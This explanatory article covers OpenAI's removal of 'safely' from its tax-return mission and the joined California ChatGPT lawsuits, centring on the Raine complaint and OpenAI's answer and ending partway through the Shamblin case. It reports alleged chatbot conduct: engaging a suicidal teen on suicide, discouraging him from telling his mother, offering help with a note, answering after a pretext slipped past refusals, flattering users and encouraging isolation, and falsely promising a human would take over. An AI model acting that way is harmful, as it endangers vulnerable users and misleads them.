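# The ChatGPT safety lawsuits pending when OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission was reported, and whether the wording matters in court

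## The change of wording and the suits then pending

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, the most widely used AI chatbot. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, added a for-profit arm in 2019, and in October 2025 reorganised into a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group, whose board the charity appoints. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider interests besides those of shareholders. Most charities in the United States file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency. The form is public and includes the charity's mission.

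In February 2026 several writers pointed out that the newest of these returns no longer described OpenAI's mission as building AI that "safely" benefits humanity. At the time, OpenAI was defending a group of lawsuits in California over suicides, delusions and other harm that users and families attributed to ChatGPT. Most of those suits concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The deletion became news because the suits were pending. Whether the wording matters to them depends first on what changed and when.

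### The old sentence and the new one

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the organization's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 on 13 November 2024. Its mission statement was the same two long sentences OpenAI had used for 2022. In the 2024 return, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, the mission statement was one short sentence.

| | Returns for 2022 and 2023 | Return for 2024 |
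|---|---|---|
| Core of the mission | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | No mention |
| Safety of the technology | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No mention |
| Sharing of benefits | "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | "all of humanity" |

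The new wording dropped both "safely" and the promise about money. It also changed the verb, so that OpenAI's task is now to bring about an outcome, whoever does the building, rather than to build something itself.

The word "safely" still appears elsewhere in the 2024 return. On the same page as the shortened mission, in its account of the year's work, OpenAI cites the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" as its reason for setting up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The mission's wording matters partly because both returns contain a statement that every organisation related to the nonprofit is "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission. It also matters for tax because, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in a blog post on the change, the tax agency can use the mission line to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose and still deserves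 its exemption.

### How old each wording is

The word "safely" appeared in OpenAI's mission statement only in the filings for 2022 and 2023. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, reviewed the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found that adding "safely" was the only significant edit in 2022. In Fortune, Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word had appeared in every earlier filing, but the list of wordings at the end of that article shows it only for 2022 and 2023. The list also has six wordings, which makes five changes, not the six in the headline.

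Safety was in the mission line before then, in a different form. From 2016 to 2020 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". In 2021 the goal became for OpenAI itself to "develop and responsibly deploy" such technology. Some form of the word "safe" therefore appeared in the mission line of every return until the one for 2024, and "safely" appeared for two years.

The new wording is older than the word "safely", which it replaced. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, already gave the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter is undated, but The Next Web (2018) quoted it on 10 April of that year. OpenAI (2019) repeated the wording the following March, when it announced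 its for-profit arm. OpenAI's website and tax forms therefore gave different missions for most of a decade.

In April 2025, seven months before Altman signed the shortened return, legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees asked two attorneys general to block the company's restructuring. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), quoted the nonprofit's Articles of Incorporation, which gave its charitable purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

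Earlier uses of this wording came with a reference to safety, which the 2024 tax return lacks. In the Charter, the next sentence commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI". In 2019, the mission continued "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

### Ebrahim's reading and OpenAI's position

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, noticed the deletion while reviewing the 2024 return. The Week republished his article for The Conversation, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, in India on 15 February 2026. He argued that the loss of both phrases signals "explicitly" that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of product safety. He cited the lawsuits to show why the change was newsworthy, but did not argue that the wording would affect their outcomes.

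The article also argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because neither the charity's mission nor the company's mentions it. All but one of the directors then sat on both boards. In the version on Tufts's site, *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, Ebrahim compared this with a prediction by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that under the new structure "safety will be prioritized". Ebrahim added that the agreement Bonta signed does not show whether Bonta knew that the reference to safety had been removed.

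Gioino's article includes what looks like a reply from OpenAI, that it had rephrased its mission and "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The quotation comes from a post of 27 December 2024, in which OpenAI (2024) explained why it had reworded its mission in 2019. As proof that OpenAI still talks about safety, Ebrahim cites its statement that the mission requires advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact" together, which is in the same post. Both statements are more than a year older than the reports they seem to answer, but they show that, before anyone complained, OpenAI held that the short and longer versions of its mission mean the same thing. At the restructuring, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* stated that the new business had the same mission as the charity, and gave that mission in its short form.

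Ebrahim's inference about priorities looks weak against this history. If the short formula means profit before safety, it already meant that in 2018, when OpenAI had no product to sell and no for-profit arm. A routine edit would explain the change at least as well, if someone preparing the first return after the restructuring replaced an old paragraph with the purpose already in the governing documents. But that would not fully explain why OpenAI dropped the clause about financial return, which had survived every earlier revision since 2016, within weeks of giving investors ordinary shares.

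The argument about accountability is stronger, and does not depend on anyone's motive. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements that allowed the restructuring require the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. A mission that does not mention safety gives the directors, and anyone challenging them, less wording to rely on.

In autumn 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still had the short version at the top of its website. The 2024 return was not the last that OpenAI would file as a tax-exempt body, contrary to what Gioino had written. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report of 1 December on the charity's return for 2025.

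### The twelve suits

Ebrahim described the lawsuits by type: psychological manipulation, wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. Their names appear in a court order from the same month, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. In it, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to bring twelve suits against OpenAI under a single judge. Lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had drawn up the petition in November 2025, summarising their own seven suits and the earlier Raine case. The other four suits were added later by notice to the court.

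| Suit | Plaintiff | Person harmed | Harm alleged | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Matthew and Maria Raine, parents | Adam Raine, 16 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | 26 August 2025 |
| Shamblin | Christopher and Alicia Shamblin, parents | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | 6 November 2025 |
| Lacey | Cedric Lacey, parent | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | 6 November 2025 |
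| Enneking | Karen Enneking, parent | Joshua Enneking, 26 or 32 (the petition has both) | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | 6 November 2025 |
| Fox | Jennifer Fox, wife | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | 6 November 2025 |
| Madden | Hannah Madden | Herself, 32 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | 6 November 2025 |
| Irwin | Jacob Irwin | Himself, 30 | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts | 6 November 2025 |
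| Brooks | Allan Brooks | Himself, 48 | Delusional disorder | 6 November 2025 |
| First County Bank | First County Bank | Victim of a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut | Death | Late 2025; notice to the court 2 January 2026 |
| Gray | Gray | Not in the order | Not in the order | January 2026; notice on the 26th |
| DeCruise | DeCruise | Not in the order | Not in the order | January 2026; notice on the 26th |
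| Jacquez | Jacquez | Not in the order | Not in the order | January 2026; notice on the 29th |

The filing dates for the last four suits are approximate. Each case number includes the year of filing, and Murphy recorded when notice of each suit reached the court. Together, these narrow the filing dates to a window of a few weeks.

The descriptions of harm are allegations and need some caution. Those in the first eight rows come from one set of lawyers, who used nearly identical words for each case and were arguing that the cases were alike. The Raines had a different firm by then and opposed the petition, so "delusional disorder" in the first row is the other lawyers' label for their son's case.

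The count of twelve is also a minimum. A thirteenth plaintiff, Taylor Rose Knowlton, appeared on a spreadsheet the petitioners emailed to the court, but Murphy left that suit out because he had no sign that anyone had given proper notice of it. An order of this kind also covers only California's state courts.

The petition summarises eight suits, five of them over deaths. The press reports' term "assisted suicide" refers to four of those five (Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Fox), in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking the section of California's Penal Code that makes it a crime to aid or encourage a suicide. The Shamblins also accuse it of manslaughter. All eight suits include claims of negligence, strict product liability and unfair business practices, although Ebrahim wrote of "others" who had filed negligence claims, as if they were a separate group.

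The plaintiffs in all eight suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make people depend on it. They point to its memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its habit of flattering and agreeing with users (sycophancy), its tendency to prolong conversations, and its availability at every hour.

Each of the eight suits in the Superior Court of California lists OpenAI, Inc. as the first defendant. That is the former name of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that files the tax return. Altman, who signed the return, is also a defendant.

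### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 13 November 2024 | Altman signs the return for 2023, with "safely" in the mission |
| April 2025 onwards | The deaths and other harms in the first eight suits occur |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue |
| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its restructuring |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more plaintiffs or families sue |
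| 17 November 2025 | Altman signs the return for 2024, without "safely"; its release follows that month |
| Late 2025 to January 2026 | First County Bank, Gray, DeCruise and Jacquez sue |
| 3 February 2026 | Murphy orders the twelve suits joined |
| 13 to 23 February 2026 | Willison, Ebrahim and Gioino write about the deletion |

When Altman signed the tax return with the shortened mission, eight of the twelve suits had already been filed and the harms in them had already happened, so nobody in those cases could have relied on the new wording or been harmed by it. Throughout the months in question, the most recent mission in OpenAI's tax filings still included "safely". A plaintiff using the mission against OpenAI would therefore quote the version OpenAI has since dropped, and OpenAI could answer that the shorter version had been on its website since 2018.

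### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The plaintiffs rely on ordinary state law, nearly all of which predates chatbots. Under strict product liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was not careless. The plaintiff has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

California has two tests for whether a product's design is defective, and a plaintiff can win on either. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. For ChatGPT, the question might be whether an ordinary user expects a chatbot to go along with talk of suicide. The risk-benefit test weighs a design's dangers against its advantages,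 taking into account how practical and how costly a safer design would have been. Under this test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. In a strict-liability claim for failure to warn, the maker is responsible for dangers it knew about or could have known about from the scientific knowledge available at the time. A negligence claim depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have given the warning.

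Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The focus moves from the product to what its makers tested, what they knew, and why they released it when they did. The four suits that cite the Penal Code use a variant called negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm replaces proof of carelessness.

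The claims over unfair business practices rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business conduct. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, such as a subscription fee. Under this law, the plaintiff can ask the court to order the money returned or the practice stopped, but cannot get compensation for an injury or a death.

Punitive damages are money that a court awards to punish the defendant, on top of compensation. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, which is a higher standard than the rest of the case requires. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Against a corporation, the plaintiff must also link that state of mind to an officer, a director or a managing agent. Relatives who sue over a death usually bring both a wrongful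 death claim, which covers their own loss, and a "survival" claim, which the dead person could have brought. Punitive damages are available only on the survival claim.

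## Raine v. OpenAI: the death of a 16-year-old

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and unnamed employees and investors. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, had begun the previous autumn. The judge in that case let most of the claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected its chatbot's output.

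The Raines have filed two complaints. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project wrote the first, and Edelson PC alone signed the amended one of 22 October 2025. The seven causes of action have the same titles in both, but the amended complaint makes a stronger claim about intent. Just after the suit began, Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that the family's lawyers had promised to prove that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market for billions of dollars. The first complaint already called the design choices deliberate. The amended complaint opens with the more specific allegation that OpenAI intentionally removed a rule that would have protected Adam.

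No court has tested the family's account, and the complete chat transcripts are under seal.

### What the family alleges happened

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. He also asked about universities and medical careers and, in October, about California's rules for teenage drivers. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely, and that the recent deaths of his dog and his grandmother had left him feeling nothing. In December he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him when his anxiety was bad. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts.

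The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide. In the three weeks before he died, he told it about four attempts. It sometimes suggested seeking help or medical attention, but it never ended a conversation. After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, it allegedly told him that for now it was "wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. The family also alleges that it offered to help him write a farewell letter, helped him get alcohol on his last night, and answered his practical questions in the hours before his death.

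The extracts Edelson PC chose are mixed. In March, ChatGPT told Adam that what he was describing was suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The complaint is also inconsistent about the offer to help with the letter, dating it five days before his death in one place and one day before in another.

### Three versions of the rule on self-harm

The amended case centres on a series of changes to OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which it has published since May 2024 as the Model Spec. The family quotes three versions of the rules.

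| Date | Document | Instructions quoted in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Snapshot of ChatGPT Model Behavior Guidelines | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 | First Model Spec | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and give crisis resources where applicable; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
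| 12 February 2025 | Revised Model Spec | Self-harm is absent from the list of disallowed content and comes under "Take extra care in risky situations"; do not "encourage or enable self-harm"; "never change or quit the conversation" |

Edelson PC bases its design theory on these texts. Under the 2022 rule, ChatGPT refused to discuss suicide, so it could not become a user's confidant on the subject. The lawyers argue that OpenAI changed the rule because it came to see such refusals as an interruption that weakened users' attachment and shortened their sessions. Five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to stay in the conversation. In February 2025 it went further and removed self-harm from the list of forbidden subjects. The lawyers argue that from then on ChatGPT followed a routine of acknowledging the feeling, reassuring the user and continuing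 the conversation, and they match Adam's last exchanges to it line by line.

They also point to changes in Adam's use after the revision. It rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March, and from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. Messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. A growing crisis could also explain these increases, so the timing alone does not prove that the revision caused them.

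The 2022 rule was also narrower than the family says. They call it a ban on "any discussion" of suicide, but the text they reproduce covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. That plausibly includes a request for information about methods, but probably not a boy writing that he feels empty. It is unclear whether the old rule would have stopped the conversations of late 2024.

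The complaint is inconsistent about when OpenAI removed the rule that ChatGPT must refuse self-harm requests. Paragraph 121 dates the removal to May 2024 and paragraph 164 to February 2025, while according to paragraph 105, the first Model Spec still contained the rule. The date matters because Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024. If OpenAI removed the rule in May, the rule never protected him. If it lasted until February, ChatGPT was already breaking it in January 2025, and the fault was that the safeguard did not work.

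OpenAI can also point out that many of the replies the family quotes broke the rules then in force. The February text required the model not to enable self-harm and to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior". The family's lawyers respond that the instructions contradicted each other. The model had to keep talking about suicide without reinforcing it, and to "assume best intentions" without asking users what they meant. That is a reasonable criticism of the drafting, but it is harder to show that the contradiction produced any particular reply.

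A return to the 2022 rule might not satisfy the experts the family cites, either. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal message by saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This goes further than replying "I can't answer that", but it is far from an instruction never to quit the conversation.

### The 377 flagged messages

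OpenAI's moderation software scores text and images for signs of self-harm, violence and sexual content. Edelson PC counts 377 messages in Adam's chats that the software flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about a user between conversations, had recorded that he was 16.

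The family argues from these figures that OpenAI tracked the crisis as it happened and chose not to act. The complaint does not explain how the family obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the chats through it after Adam's death. If they did, the 377 flags would show what OpenAI could detect, which helps a negligence claim, but they would be much weaker evidence of what anyone at the company knew. The last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm, which supports the claim that the safeguards were defective but makes it harder to argue that the software had detected the emergency.

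The family's lawyers cite ChatGPT's copyright refusals as evidence that OpenAI could have intervened. ChatGPT declines to reproduce a copyrighted book, and it refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. The lawyers describe this as stopping the conversation, but in both examples ChatGPT turned down a single request, and after refusing the picture it offered to help with something else. The examples show that OpenAI could build firm refusals, but not that it had a working system for ending conversations, which the family wants a court to order.

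### The launch and testing of GPT-4o

The family traces these failings to the spring of 2024. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. OpenAI then cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, they say, and Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Edelson PC attributes the one-week figure to unnamed "reports", and quotes an unnamed employee as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

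Several people who worked at OpenAI have criticised the haste, but much of their criticism concerned catastrophic risks from AI, not harm to distressed users. The staff who called the testing "squeezed" were on the preparedness team, which evaluates such risks. Jan Leike, who resigned within days of the launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", co-led a team working on AI that might cause catastrophic harm to humanity. The Raines still have to show that a longer schedule would have included tests of long conversations with distressed users.

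The lawyers' best evidence on this point is the system card for GPT-5, a technical report that OpenAI published with the new model in August 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when testers gave it one prompt at a time, but only 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts, although it had designed the model for long exchanges.

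The complaint does not establish that the two tests used the same questions, so harder questions may account for part of the drop. The lower score also came 15 months after the launch, so it does not by itself show what OpenAI knew in May 2024. But OpenAI supported the general point in a blog post on the day the Raines sued, writing that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

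In its negligence claims, the family treats that post as an admission that OpenAI knew of a flaw. Elsewhere, it calls the talk of degraded safeguards a "distraction" from what it considers the real problem, OpenAI's deliberate removal of the refusal rule. The two arguments fit together awkwardly, though a jury could accept both because a product can have more than one defect. The allegation of intentional misconduct, however, depends much more on the rule change than on the degraded safeguards.

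### How the seven causes of action use these facts

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 article from a University of Minnesota law journal, places Raine among cases that apply familiar injury law to a new situation. The first new question is whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict liability covers products. The family pleads that it is a "mass-market product and/or product-like software", which OpenAI could dispute before the court considers whether ChatGPT was defective.

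The family claims strict liability for design defect, arguing that GPT-4o fails both of California's tests. On the consumer-expectations test, Edelson PC argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then give him instructions and encouragement for suicide, or expect its safety features to degrade in normal use. The 73.5% score and the blog post are relevant to the second expectation. One obstacle is *Soule v. General Motors*, a 1994 decision in which California's Supreme Court confined this test to cases where ordinary users know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. People have only a few years of such experience with chatbots, though a jury may not need much to judge one that discusses suicide with a child.

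The rule changes matter more under the risk-benefit test. The family's safer alternative design is the 2022 rule, which OpenAI would struggle to call impractical after using it for almost two years. The copyright refusals are further evidence that such blocks are feasible. OpenAI would have to show that the newer design's benefits outweigh its risks. Altman outlined that argument in a post of 14 October 2025, which the family quotes against him, writing that tighter mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

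The family's claim of **strict liability for failure to warn** relies on what OpenAI knew or could have known about emotional dependency, the limits of its safeguards and the particular danger to minors. The family argues that with adequate warnings, Adam's parents could have prevented or monitored his use. The claim is weak on timing because OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that long conversations erode its safeguards, without saying when, and only knowledge available before April 2025 could have required a warning that would have helped Adam.

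The **negligent design** claim draws on the complaint's account of the launch. The lawyers argue that a reasonably careful company would have finished its testing, written consistent rules, built hard stops for conversations about suicide and checked users' ages. They also plead malice and oppression under this claim, which makes punitive damages possible. The family must tie the malice to someone senior at OpenAI, and the allegation that Altman personally overruled the safety staff could help them do so. The complaint connects him less directly with the rule changes, alleging only in general terms that he directed OpenAI's safety policies.

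The **negligent failure to warn** claim largely repeats the facts of the strict-liability warning claim. The lawyers add that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as a safe tool for homework, and that the chatbot's occasional mentions of crisis lines gave a false impression of safety. They also quote Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". The complaint doesn't date the remark, so the quote doesn't establish what he knew while Adam was alive.

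**Unfair Competition Law.** The family brings this claim against the OpenAI companies but not Altman. They accuse OpenAI of breaking the Penal Code section on encouraging suicide and of practising psychology without a licence. They say it was unfair to offer a minor what amounted to therapy without involving his parents, and misleading to market GPT-4o as safe. Adam had paid for ChatGPT Plus since at least January 2025, which meets the claim's requirement of a financial loss.

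This claim involves little money, but it is the basis for the family's request for an injunction. They want age verification, parental consent for minors, conversations that end automatically when self-harm methods come up, reports to parents, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also ask that OpenAI delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors. The Penal Code accusation appears only in this claim, so it cannot bring the parents compensation.

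The last two causes of action, wrongful death and survival, depend on the first five. In the wrongful death claim, the parents seek damages for funeral costs and the loss of their son's companionship and support. In the survival claim, they seek punitive damages and damages for his suffering before he died. Both claims rest on the allegation that OpenAI could have prevented the death by keeping the refusal rule or by ending dangerous chats.

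### The "safety mission" in the complaint

The Raines refer to OpenAI's mission to explain why they are suing the charity as well as the business, and to supply a motive. Paragraph 19 of their complaint describes the charity, OpenAI, Inc., as responsible for "establishing the organization's safety mission" and for publishing the Model Spec. Paragraph 25 adds that the charity set a "core safety mission it ultimately betrayed". To show motive, paragraphs 90 to 92 attribute Adam's death to a decision to put market dominance ahead of users' safety.

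The quotations do not support the label very well. The lawyers never quote a version of the mission that contains "safely", or any of OpenAI's tax returns. As evidence of a safety mission, they quote the aim that AI "benefits all of humanity", which OpenAI kept when it shortened its mission statement. They also quote a declaration that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The claim that OpenAI pledged to make safety "paramount" is in the lawyers' own words.

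Their chronology is also loose. They attribute the quoted aim to a charter from OpenAI's founding in 2015, but the Charter containing it dates from 2018. They then write that the mission "changed in 2019", when OpenAI took on a for-profit structure to secure Microsoft's investment. OpenAI repeated the same mission wording that year, though its structure changed and, in the family's view, so did its real priorities. Their argument is about conduct, and it predates the shortened tax return because the line about betrayal was already in the August version.

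A more useful change between the two versions concerns the Model Specs. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025) alleged that the charity had published specs "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". Edelson PC cut those words in October, when the family centred its case on the removal of the refusal rule. The charity's alleged role as publisher of the Model Spec now links it to Adam's death more directly than the mission does, because the Model Spec contains instructions for handling conversations about suicide.

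None of the 91 paragraphs that set out the causes of action mentions the mission. Each cause of action formally incorporates everything before it, so the earlier passages that mention the mission remain in the case as background. Whether a jury may hear them is a separate question of evidence.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first responded that it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing" (Fortune, 2025). It filed its legal answer on 25 November 2025.

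OpenAI mainly disputes causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company calling the death a tragedy and writing that a full reading of the chats shows that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that for years before he first used it, he had shown several serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts.

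The two sides largely agree on that history but disagree about its legal effect. The family's own complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. California requires the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only cause, and the family accuses OpenAI of failing to protect vulnerable users.

Suicide makes causation harder to prove, however. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that when a defendant was merely negligent, a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. The court applied a stricter rule to defendants who had intended to cause serious distress. The Raines' amendment alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards on purpose, but that differs from intending to distress Adam, so the stricter rule may not apply.

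OpenAI also argues in its filing, quoted by Gizmodo, that ChatGPT tried to help by directing Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. This is compatible with much of the family's account, since they acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned help before carrying on. If both sides have counted correctly, it made roughly one referral for every dozen times it mentioned suicide. Where the referrals came in the conversations and what ChatGPT wrote straight after them matter more than the number, and only the sealed transcripts can show that.

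OpenAI also argues that Adam broke ChatGPT's terms of use. Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, reported that the company attributes the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The terms require under-18s to have a parent's or guardian's consent, and forbid users to bypass protective measures or to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

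This defence and the design claim conflict over whether Adam's use was foreseeable. Under California law, a maker must allow for uses it can reasonably foresee, including some it has forbidden. OpenAI wrote instructions for conversations about suicide, so it foresaw that users would start them. Its argument that Adam bypassed safeguards is stronger. The complaint records an exchange in which ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, then answered once Adam offered an innocent reason for asking. The family replies that ChatGPT itself had suggested such a reason to him.

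OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from liability for material other people supply. For that shield to apply, OpenAI would have to overcome the objection that ChatGPT's replies come from its own product. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* lists limited liability among the company's other arguments. Particle.news' digest *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* adds a general denial and comparative fault, under which a court reduces damages by the share of blame it assigns to others.

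On the day it filed its answer, OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), in which it promised to make its case with "care, transparency, and respect". It said the answer included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", in a passage quoted by LexisNexis. It also said that the original complaint had used selected portions of chats that needed more context, so it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

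### The family's reply and the state of the case

PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". In the statement Stocktwits quotes, the family's side objected that OpenAI had not addressed their central allegations. They said that OpenAI had twice changed the Model Spec to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm, and that ChatGPT had steered Adam away from telling his parents. They also said that OpenAI and Altman "have no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life", when, by their account, ChatGPT gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note. This places the offer later than either of the dates in the complaint.

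Judge Stephen Murphy included the Raines' case in the February 2026 order that joined the twelve suits, although the Raines opposed this. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also halted all twelve suits and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a new judge took over. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still organising the plaintiffs' side in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No judge appears to have ruled on the merits of the Raines' claims or set a trial date.

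## The seven suits filed together in November 2025

On 6 November 2025, ten weeks after the Raines' first complaint, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more cases against OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped write the Raines' complaint. The Social Media Victims Law Center is a Seattle firm founded in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people. Their October 2024 case against Character.AI was the first wrongful death suit against an AI company over a chatbot. They petitioned to have one judge handle the OpenAI cases, writing that they were investigating dozens of other possible claims against the company. The Superior Court of California granted the petition in February 2026.

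Four of the seven cases concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin survived and are suing on their own behalf. The lawyers filed four cases in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. None of the four who died lived in California. Six of the seven users were adults, so arguments about parental consent and age checks, prominent in the Raine case, are little help to most of these plaintiffs.

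### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin died in Texas on 25 July 2025, aged 23, two months after finishing a master's degree in business at Texas A&M University. He came from a military family, had been an Eagle Scout and studied computer science on a full scholarship. He started using ChatGPT for coursework in October 2023. According to Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026), when he asked it in November 2023 how it was going, it answered that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. In January 2024 he told it that he had been putting off finding a therapist, and it encouraged him to see one.

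By late 2024, some months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, ChatGPT was writing to him in slang and with misspellings. He was becoming anxious and depressed, and was prescribed antidepressants that December. The following July, he wrote that he had interacted more with AI than with people over the past month and was using AI apps from 11 a.m. until 3 a.m.

On 2 June 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours, and ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line twice. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. When he wrote that he felt guilty about ignoring his mother's birthday, ChatGPT replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence "just because a calendar said 'birthday'". His parents could see that his phone had not moved for days, and on 17 June they had the police check on him. He called them while the officers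 were there, which was the last time they heard his voice. When he later ignored a call from his father, ChatGPT called it a "power move".

On his last night he talked to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours, after telling it that he intended to die. When he mentioned that he would miss his younger brother's graduation, it replied that this "ain't failure. it's just timing." According to the lawyers, ChatGPT said it loved him five times in that conversation and mentioned the crisis line once. Near the end it sent five messages saying that a human would take over, but nobody did. It had said the same on 4 July and, when he asked about it, told him that it could not connect him to anyone. After his death, his roommate suggested looking through his ChatGPT history, and his mother found the conversations.

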